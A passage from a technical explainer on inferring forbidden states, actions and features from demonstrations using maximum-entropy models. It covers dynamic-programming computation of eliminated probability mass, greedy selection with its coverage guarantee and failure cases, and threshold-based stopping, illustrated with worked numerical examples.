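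Suppose all ten demonstrations in the route example avoid a1, but one crosses b1. The constraint method discards b1 and selects a1, with a drop of 0.693. If the earlier score is applied with the nominal model in place of random actions, b1 still scores 0.551, not far below a1, and a rule against both places scores 1.146, more than either alone. The observer would then keep a rule about b1, but it would describe what people usually do and could no longer be treated as an absolute prohibition.

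A score built this way needs another safeguard, because replacing a rule with its opposite changes s to 1 − s and q to 1 − q, which leaves the divergence unchanged. If every demonstrator crossed b1, the rule "avoid b1" would score −ln 0.6 = 0.511, even though nobody followed it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore give zero probability to any rule that demonstrators satisfy less often than random actions do. The constraint method doesn't have this problem, since it discards any candidate that a demonstration violates.

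The two methods also start from different models. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compare behaviour with random actions, which are unlikely to reach a goal, so a rule can score well just because it describes goal-directed behaviour. In their experiment, they dealt with this by attaching the robot's known task to every candidate rule. Scobee and Sastry put the known task into the reward, so their nominal model already predicts goal-directed behaviour and a constraint gets credit only for what the task leaves unexplained.

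Both methods rely on deterministic transitions. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, show why with the example of a robot that a downward wind sometimes pushes off course. The ordinary maximum-entropy model lets the robot's predicted choices depend on how the wind will turn out. The model therefore discounts the chance of slipping and fails to predict that a robot that has slipped will correct its path. Conditioning on a constraint has the same flaw when outcomes are random. Suppose a robot that takes a path beside lava falls in three times out of ten. Conditioning on never touching lava keeps only the crossings in which the robot stays on the path, as though it could control the outcome. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia instead use a model based on maximum causal entropy, in which each choice can depend only on what has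 happened so far.

### Why the number of demonstrations drops out

The divergence depends on the share of demonstrations that follow each trajectory, so repeating the whole set leaves it unchanged. Twenty demonstrations split evenly between a2–b2 and a3–b2 give the same divergences as two: 1.630, 0.714 and 0.020. With N demonstrations, a constraint raises the log-likelihood by N times the drop in divergence, because the log-likelihood sums over demonstrations while the divergence averages over them. Forbidding b1 makes two demonstrations 2.5² = 6.25 times as likely, and twenty demonstrations about 91 million times as likely.

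*Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory* (Shlens, 2014) defines the average likelihood of n measurements as the nth root of their likelihood, because the likelihood itself shrinks with every new measurement, even under a good model. For the two routes, the average likelihood is √0.0096 = 0.098 under the nominal model and √0.24 = 0.49 under the final one. This is a fivefold increase, and it would be the same for twenty demonstrations.

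Scobee and Sastry chose KL divergence for their stopping threshold because a threshold on the likelihood would mean something different for every number of demonstrations. However, the drop in KL divergence doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. If b1 were allowed, two people would both avoid it by chance 16% of the time, while twenty people would all avoid it about once in 90 million times, yet the drop would be 0.916 in both cases.

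### A close fit can be wrong

Copying a set of demonstrations doesn't change the divergence, but collecting new ones usually does. Suppose a room has 1,000 equally likely routes and no forbidden places, and the observer's model is exactly right. After one demonstration, the divergence is ln 1,000 = 6.91, because the demonstrated route makes up all of the data and the model gives it a probability of 0.001. After ten demonstrations along ten different routes, the divergence is ln 100 = 4.61. It reaches zero only when people have used every route equally often.

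With that single demonstration, the correct model has a divergence of 6.91, while a completely wrong model that forbids the other 999 routes has a divergence of zero. Scobee and Sastry saw a milder version of this problem on their simulated grid, where they averaged each result over ten independent sets of demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the divergence could be very low even though a high proportion of the selected constraints were false positives.

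The fit can also stay poor after the observer has found every constraint. In the earlier case of 99 walks along a3–b2 and one along a2–b2, the two constraints lower the divergence by the same 0.916 and 0.693, but 0.856 remains. Even if a1 and b1 are the only forbidden places, the fit is poor because the nominal model is wrong about how people divide between the two routes.

Two different constraints can also give the same fit. Forbidding the last square of a one-way corridor closes off the whole corridor, so it gives the same divergence as forbidding the first square, however many people the observer watches.

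## Computing how much probability a candidate removes

In the example with six routes, finding p took a single addition because the table listed every route. Listing every route is impractical on all but very small grids. With eight possible moves per step, there are up to 8¹², or about 69 billion, ways to take 12 steps.

Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every trajectory by using dynamic programming, which solves each repeated part of a problem only once. Two people on the same square with the same number of steps left have the same possible futures, however they got there, so the observer can sum over those futures once and reuse the answer. Scobee and Sastry do this in two passes. A backward pass computes how likely the agent is to take each action at each moment, and a forward pass computes what share of trajectories would violate each candidate.

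### The backward pass

Let Z_t(s) be the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways to continue from state s after t steps. At the horizon T there is nothing left to do, so Z_T(s) is 1 if a trajectory may end in s and 0 if it may not. The observer then works back from T one step at a time:

Z_t(s) = Σ exp(r(s, a)) Z_{t+1}(s′).

The sum runs over the actions a allowed in s, and s′ is the state that a leads to. If there is a single starting state, its value at t = 0 is the partition function Z. The probability of each action is its share of the sum:

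π_t(a | s) = exp(r(s, a)) Z_{t+1}(s′) / Z_t(s).

These probabilities form a policy, a rule for how the agent acts in each state, and they reproduce the exponential formula exactly. Multiplying them along a trajectory cancels each Z in a numerator with the Z in the next denominator, leaving exp(R)/Z.

In a small invented example, a person in a hall can step through the exit or into a side room that leads only back to the hall. Each of these moves has a reward of −ln 2, which halves the trajectory's weight, and waiting at the exit has a reward of 0. The person has five steps and must finish at the exit. This allows three trajectories: straight out (weight 1/2), one visit to the side room (1/8) and two visits (1/32). The weights add up to 21/32, or 0.656. The backward pass gives the same total without listing the trajectories.

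| Steps taken | Z_t in the hall | Chance of going to the exit | Chance of entering the side room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 | 0.762 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The person becomes less likely to enter the side room as time runs out, because fewer of the routes through it can still be completed. The policy therefore varies with time, although the hall stays the same.

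The published algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues simplifies this by approximating an endless horizon with a long fixed one and using the action probabilities from the end of the backward pass at every step. In the hall, the chance of a second visit to the side room would then be 0.238 instead of the correct 0.2. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that this algorithm and its 2010 revision compute visit frequencies only approximately, which Ziebart confirmed to them. They focus on a shortcut that both versions take when transitions are random. Their own exact algorithm learned rewards better than the approximate ones. An observer who wants an exact p should keep Z_t for every time step, and Scobee and Sastry's forward pass accepts a time-varying policy.

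### Why visit counts are not enough

The forward pass of Ziebart and colleagues starts from the agent's initial position and uses the policy to calculate the probability of being in each state after each step. Adding these probabilities over time gives the expected number of visits to each state. They need these counts to fit a reward because an agent that crosses a muddy patch twice incurs the penalty for it twice.

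A single visit to a forbidden cell rules out a trajectory, so the probability a constraint removes is the probability of visiting the cell at least once, not the expected number of visits. If a trajectory enters a cell twice with probability 0.5 and otherwise never enters it, the expected count is 1, but forbidding the cell removes only 0.5 of the probability. An expected count can also exceed 1, and using it as p would then make the KL drop −ln(1 − p) undefined.

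Using counts can also change which candidate ranks first. Suppose 40% of trajectories cross cell A three times each and 60% cross cell B once. The expected counts are 1.2 and 0.6, which puts A ahead, but forbidding B removes more probability.

### The forward pass

Scobee and Sastry fix this by tracking two numbers for each state and time. D_t(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s after t steps. Φ_t(s) is the probability that the agent is in s after t steps and has already used the candidate, so it never exceeds D_t(s). D_0(s) is the starting distribution, and Φ_0(s) is zero everywhere.

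Let φ(s, a) be 1 if taking action a in state s would violate the candidate and 0 otherwise. The update has two parts:

Δ_t(s, a) = φ(s, a) × (D_t(s) − Φ_t(s))

Φ_{t+1}(s′) = Σ (Φ_t(s) + Δ_t(s, a)) × π_t(a | s).

The sum in the second line runs over every state-action pair that leads to s′. D_{t+1}(s′) comes from the same sum with D_t(s) in place of the bracketed expression.

The difference D_t(s) − Φ_t(s) is the probability of being in s without having used the candidate yet. Multiplying by φ(s, a) keeps that probability if the action uses the candidate and discards it otherwise, so Δ covers trajectories that use the candidate for the first time. Φ_t(s) covers trajectories that have already used it. Multiplying both by π_t(a | s) gives the probability that moves to the next state through action a. After T steps, the observer sums Φ_T(s) over all states to get p.

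With the side room as the candidate, 0.238 of the probability is in the room after one step, but Φ is still zero because the algorithm records a visit when the person acts there. When the person steps back into the hall, all 0.238 counts as having used the room. A fifth of it, 0.048, then enters the room again. D and Φ are now both 0.048, so their difference is zero and the second visit adds nothing. The final p is 0.238, whereas the expected number of visits is 0.286.

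The partition function gives the same answer. Forbidding the side room leaves only the direct route, so Z falls from 0.656 to 0.5, which is 76.2% of its old value.

### States, actions and features on one scale

The forward pass can use the 0-or-1 features for states and actions directly, but other features can take values of any size. On Scobee and Sastry's grid, for instance, a diagonal move covers more distance than a straight one. Scobee and Sastry therefore replace each value with an *indicator*, which is 1 if the feature is above zero and 0 otherwise.

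The k features, |S| states and |A| actions together give one list of k + |S| + |A| indicators. The forward pass updates the whole list at once, so a single run gives p for all 92 minimal constraints on the grid. Each p is a share of the same set of trajectories, so the observer can compare "never enter this square" directly with "never move diagonally up and left".

A candidate can have a large p and still not be a constraint. The distance feature has p = 1 because every move on the grid covers some distance, but every demonstration also contains this feature, so the compatibility condition rules it out. Adding a constraint changes the policy everywhere, so both passes have to run again before the next selection.

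With at most 648 state-action pairs and 92 indicators, this method needs only about 60,000 updates of Φ per time step, whereas without it the observer would have to list billions of trajectories.

The forward pass also gives the share of trajectories that have used each candidate by any earlier time. Scobee and Sastry suggest that this history could help with rules that depend on what the agent has already done, such as "don't walk on the carpet after stepping in water", but they leave this to future work.

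### Dead ends

Scobee and Sastry call a state with no allowed actions an empty state. They forbid every action that leads into an empty state and repeat this until nothing changes. Each round before the last must empty at least one new state, so the process always ends.

The backward pass handles much of this automatically. An empty state has no actions to sum over, so its Z_t is zero before the horizon, and any action leading there has probability zero. If all of a state's actions lead to empty states, its own Z_t is zero too, and so on backwards. Running out of time has the same effect. In the hall example, a person in the side room with one step left can't reach the exit, so Z_4 there is zero, and so is the probability of entering the room at that point.

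The forward pass can miss some trajectories that the dead-end rule forbids. Suppose the candidate is the last square of a one-way corridor and trajectories may stop anywhere when time runs out. A trajectory that is halfway along the corridor at the horizon hasn't reached the last square, so the forward pass leaves it out of p. The dead-end rule would forbid that trajectory, because the rule closes the whole corridor. The discrepancy disappears if every trajectory has to reach a goal beyond the corridor, since any trajectory that enters must then cross the last square.

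Random transitions complicate the rule, because an action may lead to an empty state only some of the time. In an appendix, Scobee and Sastry suggest treating the demonstrations as a sample with all the failures filtered out. If an action leads to an empty state 20% of the time, the observer removes that outcome and divides the probabilities of the others by 0.8. The action also appears less often in the demonstrations than the agent chose it, so the observer multiplies its weight by 0.8 before rescaling the action probabilities. Scobee and Sastry stress that these adjustments describe the demonstrations, not how the system behaves.

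Control theorists call the set of states from which failure is inevitable the *backward reachable tube*. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, use the example of a car driving through a forest. The failure set is the space the trees occupy. The tube includes that space and every combination of position and speed from which the car can no longer avoid a tree.

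A driver who avoids the trees and a driver who avoids the whole tube have the same best policies. Anyone who enters the tube will hit a tree, so a driver who never hits a tree never enters the tube. And since the trees are part of the tube, avoiding the tube also means avoiding the trees. We therefore can't tell from safe demonstrations which of the two the driver was trying to avoid.

The tie between the first and last squares of a one-way corridor is a simple example of this. The tube also depends on how the agent moves. A car with better brakes can safely get closer to a tree at the same speed, so Qadri and colleagues warn against transferring learned constraints directly to a vehicle that handles differently.

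### Computing the ratio directly

McPherson and colleagues found a way to do without the forward pass. For each candidate, they compute the ratio F_t(s) of the new Z_t(s), with the candidate added, to the current one. At the horizon F_T(s) is 1. In a deterministic MDP, the earlier values follow from

F_t(s) = Σ π_t(a | s) × c(s, a) × F_{t+1}(s′),

where c(s, a) is 1 if the candidate allows the action and 0 if it doesn't. For a state constraint, the actions that lead into the forbidden state also get a zero.

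F_t(s) is the probability that an agent in state s after t steps, whose policy does not account for the candidate, will finish without violating it. At the starting state, F_0 is 1 − p. In the hall example with the side room as the candidate, F_0 is 0.762 × 1 + 0.238 × 0 = 0.762, so p is 0.238, as before.

Their formula also covers random transitions by averaging the logarithm of F over the possible next states and then taking the exponential. When only one next state is possible, the logarithm and exponential cancel, leaving the simpler version above.

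The recursion uses the same action probabilities as the backward pass, so the observer can compute Z and the ratios for all candidates in one sweep. It also gives a ratio for every possible starting state. If demonstrations start in different states, adding a candidate constraint multiplies the likelihood of each demonstration by 1/F_0 for its own starting state, and the observer can compare candidates by the product of these factors.

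McPherson and colleagues give the running time as O(|S|²(|S| + |A|)), the same as for Scobee and Sastry's method. Here |S| + |A| is the number of candidates if each one forbids a single state or action, and |S|² is the number of pairs of a state and a next state. The bound omits the published algorithm's loops over time steps and actions, so it is best read as a guide to how the running time grows with the number of states. With many more states than actions, doubling the number of states makes the calculation take about eight times as long. In a deterministic MDP, a program can look up the one next state directly, which reduces the factor to about four.

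### Turning continuous movement into a table

Both versions need a finite table of states, but a swinging pendulum or a person standing up moves continuously. In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021), Stocking, McPherson and colleagues worked out how to build a suitable table and tested it on simulated pendulums.

The state of a simple pendulum is its angle and angular velocity, and the agent controls it by applying torque at the base. Stocking and colleagues divide the possible angles and velocities into rectangular cells. With ten divisions of each, a cell covers 36 degrees of angle and 1.2 radians per second of velocity. For each cell and torque, they simulate the pendulum's motion from the centre of the cell for a fixed time step, and the cell where it ends up becomes the next state. They can't let the pendulum move to any neighbouring cell, as an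 agent on a grid can, because a pendulum swinging quickly one way can't suddenly reverse.

A fast pendulum can pass over a cell in one time step. If the table held only the start and end cells, the agent could jump through a forbidden region without violating the constraint. So the table also lists every candidate region that the simulated path crosses, and a constraint on a region rules out every transition that crosses it.

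The table is only approximate, because starting elsewhere in a cell could lead to a different next state or a different set of crossings. The observer doesn't have to convert the demonstrations into sequences of cells, because the compatibility condition only requires a list of the candidate regions that each demonstration enters. The observer can get this list by sampling points along the real path.

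Stocking and colleagues tested this with 100 candidate cells, in separate trials for each of two forbidden cells. Simulated demonstrators had five seconds to move the pendulum between two randomly chosen states with as little torque as possible. The researchers drew 100 pairs of states and discarded those where the pendulum couldn't reach the goal in time, which left 65 trajectories. With a suitable time step, the true constraint ranked among the five most likely candidates after nine demonstrations.

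This held for tables with 100 to 1,600 states, but the coarsest table was sensitive to the time step. At 0.2 seconds, the pendulum often couldn't leave its cell before the step ended. The model then put it back at the centre of the same cell, so it never left. With 400 or more states, performance was stable across the time steps tested. Adding states made the table track the pendulum's motion more closely up to about 900 states, but beyond 400 it barely improved the predictions of which regions the pendulum would cross. I think this is encouraging, because p depends only on those crossings and the observer can accept some error in the exact path.

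A top-five ranking is still weaker than a correct identification because the greedy method adds only the top candidate in each round. The test was also favourable because the forbidden region exactly matched one of the candidate cells.

Their next test didn't have that advantage. It used a pendulum that can change length, which researchers have used to model a person standing up from a chair. Stocking and colleagues hope to find the movements that people with lower back pain avoid, as a clue to its cause. The state now had four dimensions, with angle and length divided into ten intervals each and their velocities into five each, for a total of 2,500 states. The candidates were 100 combinations of angle and length, and the true forbidden region didn't line up with any of them. After five simulated demonstrations, the two top-ranked candidates closely matched the true region. The calculation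 took about five minutes on a single processor core.

That is one simulated example without patients, but the timing matters for use in a clinic. Since p doesn't depend on the demonstrations, a clinician who fixes the start and end of the movement can compute p before the patient arrives. Checking the patient's movements against the candidates is then almost instantaneous. Stocking and colleagues also use p to estimate how likely the top candidate is to be a real constraint.

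### Larger systems

The table grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Ten divisions per dimension give 10,000 states in four dimensions and 100 million in eight.

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces*, Stocking, McPherson and Matthew (2022) therefore replaced the table with sampling. They used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose actions, to approximate the maximum-entropy distribution. They then drew trajectories from this distribution and counted how many entered each candidate region. For example, if 200 of 1,000 sampled trajectories enter a region, the estimate of p is 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.013. They demonstrated the method on two continuous systems, including a person driving a model car.

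Anwar and colleagues replace the list of candidates with a neural network that scores each state-action pair from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). A trajectory's score is the product of its pairs' scores. Training raises the scores of pairs in the demonstrations and lowers the scores of pairs in trajectories sampled from an agent that follows the current constraints. If the demonstrators and the agent use the same pairs equally often, the two effects cancel. Pairs that the agent uses and the demonstrators avoid end up with low scores.

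This works even when there are too many states to list in a table. One of the simulated robots has 113 state dimensions, and dividing each into just two parts would give about 10³⁴ states. The true constraint in that test only barred the robot from the area beyond a certain point behind it. With the learned constraints, the robot matched the expert's performance, but so did an adapted imitation-learning method. However, the network doesn't produce a p for each candidate, so the observer loses the ranked list of candidates and the exact KL drop for each one.

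## Why constraints are added one at a time

One run of the forward pass gives the eliminated mass of every candidate constraint, but a real agent usually faces several constraints at once. For example, a sofa covers several squares of floor, and a road can have both a speed limit and a solid white line. The observer wants the group of constraints that removes the most probability without ruling out a demonstration, but finding that group is much harder than ranking individual constraints.

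### A maximum coverage problem

When candidates overlap, as in the example with six routes, their joint eliminated mass is less than the sum of their individual masses. Two squares in the same narrow corridor might each have an eliminated mass of 0.3, and forbidding both would still remove only 0.3. To be sure of finding the best group, the observer would therefore have to compute a joint mass for every possible group. The 92 minimal constraints on Scobee and Sastry's grid form 4,186 pairs, about 49 million groups of five and about 7 trillion groups of ten. Each additional candidate doubles the total number of groups.

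Scobee and Sastry recognised this as a version of the *maximum coverage problem*, which asks for the k sets that together cover the most. The lecture slides *Approximation Algorithm* illustrate it with cameras in a gallery. Each possible camera position has a view of part of the floor, and the owner can afford k cameras. Two cameras with excellent views are a poor choice if they show the same room. In the weighted version, some parts of the floor count for more than others.

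| Maximum coverage | Gallery | Constraint inference |
|---|---|---|
| Element | Patch of floor | Trajectory |
| Weight | Importance of the patch | Probability under the nominal model |
| Set | View from one place | Trajectories that one candidate forbids |
| k | Number of cameras | Number of constraints |

The observer first drops every candidate that a demonstration violates, and can then combine the rest freely.

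Maximum coverage is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every instance would also yield fast methods for a large family of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of them. Finding the smallest complete cover is already known to be NP-hard, and anyone who could solve maximum coverage quickly could find that cover by trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the chosen sets covered everything.

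Any coverage problem can also be translated into a constraint inference problem if the candidates include features. Proving that constraint inference is hard requires this direction, since translating constraint inference into coverage might produce only easy coverage problems. The translated MDP has one action for each element, and each action takes the agent to the goal in a single move. The reward of each action is the logarithm of the element's weight, and each set becomes a feature shared by the actions of its elements. One extra action without any features serves as the demonstration. The best k feature constraints in this MDP are then the best k sets in the original problem, so constraint inference is NP-hard too. This is a worst-case result, and a particular room may be easy.

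### The greedy loop

Scobee and Sastry therefore use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step without looking ahead. It starts with no inferred constraints and repeats four steps:

1. Run the backward and forward passes on the current model to get p for every candidate.
2. Among the candidates that no demonstration violates, pick the one with the largest p.
3. Stop if its KL drop is at or below the threshold d.
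4. Otherwise, add it to the current model and return to step 1.

To reach ten constraints from a list of 92, the observer compares at most 875 masses.

Adding a constraint changes the masses of the remaining candidates. Suppose the constraints selected so far have removed a total of m of the nominal probability, and a candidate would remove a further g. Its eliminated mass in the current model is

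p = g / (1 − m).

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the candidate that removes the most new nominal probability always has the largest p. The gallery owner would likewise put each new camera where it covers the most floor that the existing cameras miss.

In the corridor example, the second square's probability mass falls from 0.3 to zero once the observer forbids the first square, so the greedy loop ranks it below any candidate that would rule out trajectories not already excluded.

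The loop can select different kinds of constraints. With 100 demonstrations on the simulated grid, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm selected a feature constraint first, then an action constraint, and then state constraints. McPherson and colleagues ran the same loop on a grid where each move had a 10% chance of slipping in a random direction. The first three constraints sharply raised the likelihood of their 100 simulated demonstrations, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. The fifth was still a true constraint, but the sixth was not.

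### How much the greedy loop can lose

Scobee and Sastry's Theorem 1 limits how far the greedy choice can fall behind the best group of the same size. Let m_i be the total nominal probability that the greedy loop has removed after i rounds, and let M_i be the most that any i compatible candidates could remove together. Then

m_i ≥ (1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i) × M_i.

| Rounds i | Guaranteed share of the best possible removal |
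|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.672 |
| 10 | 0.651 |
| Very many | tends to 0.632 |

The 1 − 1/e bound comes from *Analysis of the greedy approach in problems of maximum k-coverage* (Hochbaum and Pathria, 1998). Scobee and Sastry's own proof consists of matching trajectories to elements and candidate constraints to sets.

For example, suppose the best pair of constraints removes 0.8 of the probability. At least one of the pair must remove 0.4 or more by itself, so the greedy loop's first choice removes at least 0.4. If it removes exactly 0.4, adding the best pair would still remove at least another 0.4. One of the two must remove at least half of that by itself, so the second choice removes at least 0.2. The total is at least 0.6, which is 75% of 0.8.

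The general proof repeats this step. Fix a number of constraints k, and let M be the probability that the best k candidates remove together. After j rounds, the greedy loop has removed m_j. Adding all k of the best candidates at this point would remove at least M − m_j more. If the observer measures their gains separately in the current model, those gains add up to at least the same amount, because any trajectory that two of them forbid counts twice. At least one of the k candidates must therefore have a gain of (M − m_j)/k or more, and the greedy loop picks a candidate with at least that gain. The shortfall after the next round is then

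M − m_{j+1} ≤ (1 − 1/k) × (M − m_j).

Before the first round, the shortfall is M. After k rounds it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × M, which gives the theorem when k = i.

The proof depends on diminishing gains, a property called submodularity. A candidate's gain can fall as the observer adds other constraints, but it can't rise, because a trajectory can only be removed once. The greedy bound applies to any submodular quantity that starts at zero and never falls when something is added.

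The dead-end rule can break this property. Suppose 30% of trajectories pass through a one-way door into a certain square just as time runs out, and the only exits from that square lead to two neighbouring squares. Forbidding only one neighbour leaves these trajectories allowed, but forbidding both leaves the square with no exit, so the dead-end rule closes it and removes the 30%. Forbidding the second neighbour therefore removes more trajectories after the first is forbidden than it would alone, and the bound no longer follows. Scobee and Sastry's proof doesn't cover this case. It can't arise if every trajectory has to reach the goal, because any trajectory through the square must then use one of the exits.

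McPherson and colleagues cite the same bound for random transitions without proving it separately. The coverage argument above requires the total to be a plain sum over trajectories, but their partition function is not one when transitions are random.

The guarantee for two rounds can't be improved. Maheshwari, in *Max k-coverage*, gives an example with two sets that each cover a different half of the elements, and a third that covers slightly more than half. With 100 elements, the third set could cover 52, taking 26 from each half. The greedy method picks it first, and either of the other sets then adds only 24 elements, for a total of 76 of the 100. As the number of elements grows, the share covered tends to 75%.

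A much better method for large problems is unlikely to exist. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a 1 − 1/e share of the best possible coverage on every maximum coverage problem.

However, the greedy loop can close the gap by selecting more constraints. The same proof shows that after l rounds it has removed at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^l of what the best k candidates remove. For the best pair (k = 2), this lower bound is 75% after two rounds, 87.5% after three and about 94% after four.

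The observer doesn't need exact masses either. Hochbaum and Pathria show that if each choice gains at least a fraction β of the largest available gain, the greedy method still achieves at least 1 − 1/e^β of the best coverage. This β is unrelated to the one in the exponential formula. For β = 0.95, the guarantee falls only from 63.2% to 61.3%. This tolerance is useful when the observer estimates masses from sampled trajectories, as Stocking, McPherson and Matthew do for continuous systems.

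### A bad first choice

This example, with invented numbers, shows how a greedy first choice can go wrong. A room has five routes to the door. Two pieces of furniture, O1 and O2, block all but one of them, so every demonstrator takes the remaining route, x0. The observer can't see the furniture. A strip of carpet, G, lies across two of the blocked routes, but people may walk on it.

| Route | Nominal probability | Candidates that forbid it |
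|---|---|---|
| x0 (demonstrated) | 0.04 | none |
| x1 | 0.25 | O1, G |
| x2 | 0.23 | O1 |
| x3 | 0.25 | O2, G |
| x4 | 0.23 | O2 |

O1 and O2 each have an eliminated mass of 0.25 + 0.23 = 0.48. G, the carpet, has an eliminated mass of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so the greedy loop selects it first.

The surviving routes are x0, x2 and x4, with a total nominal probability of 0.50. O1 would now remove only x2, and O2 only x4, so each has a mass of 0.23/0.50 = 0.46. If the observer breaks the tie by choosing O1, the two greedily chosen constraints will have removed 0.73 of the original probability. O1 and O2 together would have removed 0.96, so the greedy choices remove 0.73/0.96, or about 76%, of that amount, just above the guaranteed 75%.

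Forbidding G and O1 instead of O1 and O2 greatly reduces the likelihood of the demonstrations. The first pair leaves x0 and x4, and x0 has a probability of 0.04/0.27 = 0.148. The model gives x4 the other 85%, although nobody has ever taken it. The correct pair, O1 and O2, leaves only x0, which then has a probability of 1. Each demonstration is therefore 6.75 times as likely under the correct pair. Over ten demonstrations, the likelihood ratio is 6.75¹⁰, or about 2 × 10⁸.

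A third round corrects the predictions. O2 now has a mass of 0.23/0.27 = 0.852, and adding it leaves only x0. But G is now redundant, because O1 forbids x1 and O2 forbids x3. The algorithm never removes a constraint, so the carpet stays on the list as a false positive. This error doesn't affect the predictions for this room and task, but if the observer uses the list to plan a robot's route in another room where the shortest route crosses the same carpet, the robot will take an unnecessary detour.

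More demonstrations along x0 wouldn't help, since the ranking comes from the nominal model. The greedy loop selects G over O1 because x3 has a slightly higher probability than x2. If the nominal probabilities of the two pairs were swapped, with 0.23 for x1 and x3 and 0.25 for x2 and x4, the loop would select O1 and O2 and never add G. A demonstration that crossed the carpet on another route would also solve the problem, because G would then be incompatible with the demonstrations.

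### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem guarantees that greedy selection removes a certain share of the mass that the best group of constraints would remove, but the likelihood of a demonstration depends on the mass that remains. A modest shortfall therefore matters much more when the best group would have removed almost all the mass.

Suppose the greedy loop picks two constraints that remove only the guaranteed 75% of the probability that the best pair removes. If the best pair removes half the probability, each demonstration is 1.25 times as likely under the best pair as under the greedy one. This factor rises to 7 if the best pair removes 0.96, and to about 26 if it removes 0.99. For n demonstrations, the likelihoods differ by the factor raised to the nth power. The guarantee on the likelihood is therefore weakest when a few constraints explain the behaviour almost completely.

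The KL divergence doesn't have diminishing gains, so the theorem can't be applied to it directly. In the furniture example, the nominal probability removed in each round falls from 0.50 to 0.23 and then stays there, as diminishing gains require. But the KL divergence drops by 0.693, 0.616 and then 1.910, so the last constraint reduces it the most.

A high likelihood doesn't guarantee that the inferred constraints are the true ones either. *Approximation Algorithm* contains a standard example in which two sets cover everything but the greedy method uses many more. In a version for constraints, there are 31 equally likely routes, one of which is demonstrated. Two real constraints forbid 15 routes each, with no overlap. Four other candidates, which don't bind the agent, forbid 16, 8, 4 and 2 routes, also with no overlap. Each of these four shares half of its routes with one real constraint and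 half with the other.

The greedy loop first picks the candidate that forbids 16 routes, because each of the two real constraints forbids only 15. Each real constraint would then forbid only 7 new routes, so the loop next picks a candidate that forbids 8. In the following two rounds, the selected candidate again forbids one more new route than either real constraint, 4 to 3 and then 2 to 1. After four rounds, the model forbids all 30 undemonstrated routes and gives the demonstrated one a probability of 1. The fit is perfect, but all four selected constraints are false positives. With ten such candidates and 2,046 undemonstrated routes, the loop would select all ten.

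Hochbaum and Pathria prove that the greedy method achieves complete coverage using a number of sets within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. This limits the number of constraints inferred, but it doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

### Possible remedies

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm has no step for revising earlier choices, but a pruning pass could be added at the end. The observer would remove each selected constraint in turn, recompute the partition function, and restore the constraint only if the value had risen. In the furniture example after three rounds, removing G changes nothing, so the observer drops it. Removing O1 makes x2 possible again, so O1 stays. Constraints have to be tested one at a time because two constraints can each be redundant only while the other remains. If the list contained two squares from the same corridor, for example, removing both at once would reopen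 the corridor.

If the loop stopped after adding G and O1, pruning would remove neither, since only G blocks x3 and only O1 blocks x2. Pruning would also remove none of the four false positives in the example with 31 routes, because each forbids some routes that the others don't.

With few candidates, the observer could search the combinations exactly. The forward pass can compute the joint mass of a pair if the observer adds an indicator that is 1 whenever an action violates either member. Checking all 4,186 pairs on the simulated grid would take about 2.7 million updates per time step, which is about 45 times as many as for single candidates but still easy for a computer. Checking all groups of five would take about 32 billion. Demonstrations help by ruling out candidates beforehand. If only 20 remain, there are about a million groups in total, counting all sizes.

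Exact search would find O1 and O2 in the furniture example and the two real constraints among the 31 routes. It would still need a limit on the number of constraints or a penalty for each one. It can also return the wrong constraints. If the four smaller prohibitions had been the real ones, a search for the shortest complete explanation would have returned the other two.

Another option is to let the algorithm remove constraints it added earlier. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) describes a random sampling method for a related problem, in which an expert states preferences between demonstrations. At each step, the algorithm picks a feature at random and proposes either changing whether it is a constraint or using a new penalty weight. It then compares the likelihood before and after to decide whether to accept the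 change.

A similar sampler could work with the likelihood used here. In the furniture example, with ten demonstrations and a uniform prior, it would include O1 and O2 in almost every sample and G in about half of them. G would stay at its prior probability of one half because the demonstrations contain no evidence about the carpet once the furniture explains the detours. The greedy loop would list all three constraints without distinguishing between them.

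## Deciding when to stop adding constraints

Without a stopping rule, the greedy loop would continue until it had forbidden almost everything the demonstrations didn't use. Scobee and Sastry stop it with a threshold, d. The algorithm adds the best remaining candidate only if the resulting drop in KL divergence, −ln(1 − p), is greater than d. Otherwise it returns the constraints selected so far.

### What the threshold means

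A candidate constraint lowers the KL divergence by more than d when the fraction p of the current model's probability that it removes is greater than 1 − e^(−d). Each demonstration then becomes more than e^d times as likely. For d = 0.1, the constraint must remove more than about 9.5% of the probability.

| d | Mass a candidate must exceed | Factor by which each demonstration must become more likely |
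|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.01 |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 1.65 |
| 1 | 63.2% | 2.72 |

These percentages refer to the current model, not the nominal one. Once the selected constraints have removed 80% of the nominal probability, a candidate has to remove only 9.5% of the remaining 20%, which is 1.9% of the original total. A square well short of the threshold in the first round can therefore pass it in the fifth without any new evidence about that square.

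The threshold d also limits how many constraints the algorithm can add, because each one must reduce the divergence by more than d and the reductions can't sum to more than the starting divergence. The example with six routes starts at 1.630, so a threshold of 0.8 allows at most two constraints. The algorithm adds only b1, which reduces the divergence by 0.916, because the reduction for a1 is 0.693.

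The candidates, the demonstrations and the nominal model determine the order in which the algorithm selects constraints, and d only determines when it stops.

### Why the threshold is on KL divergence

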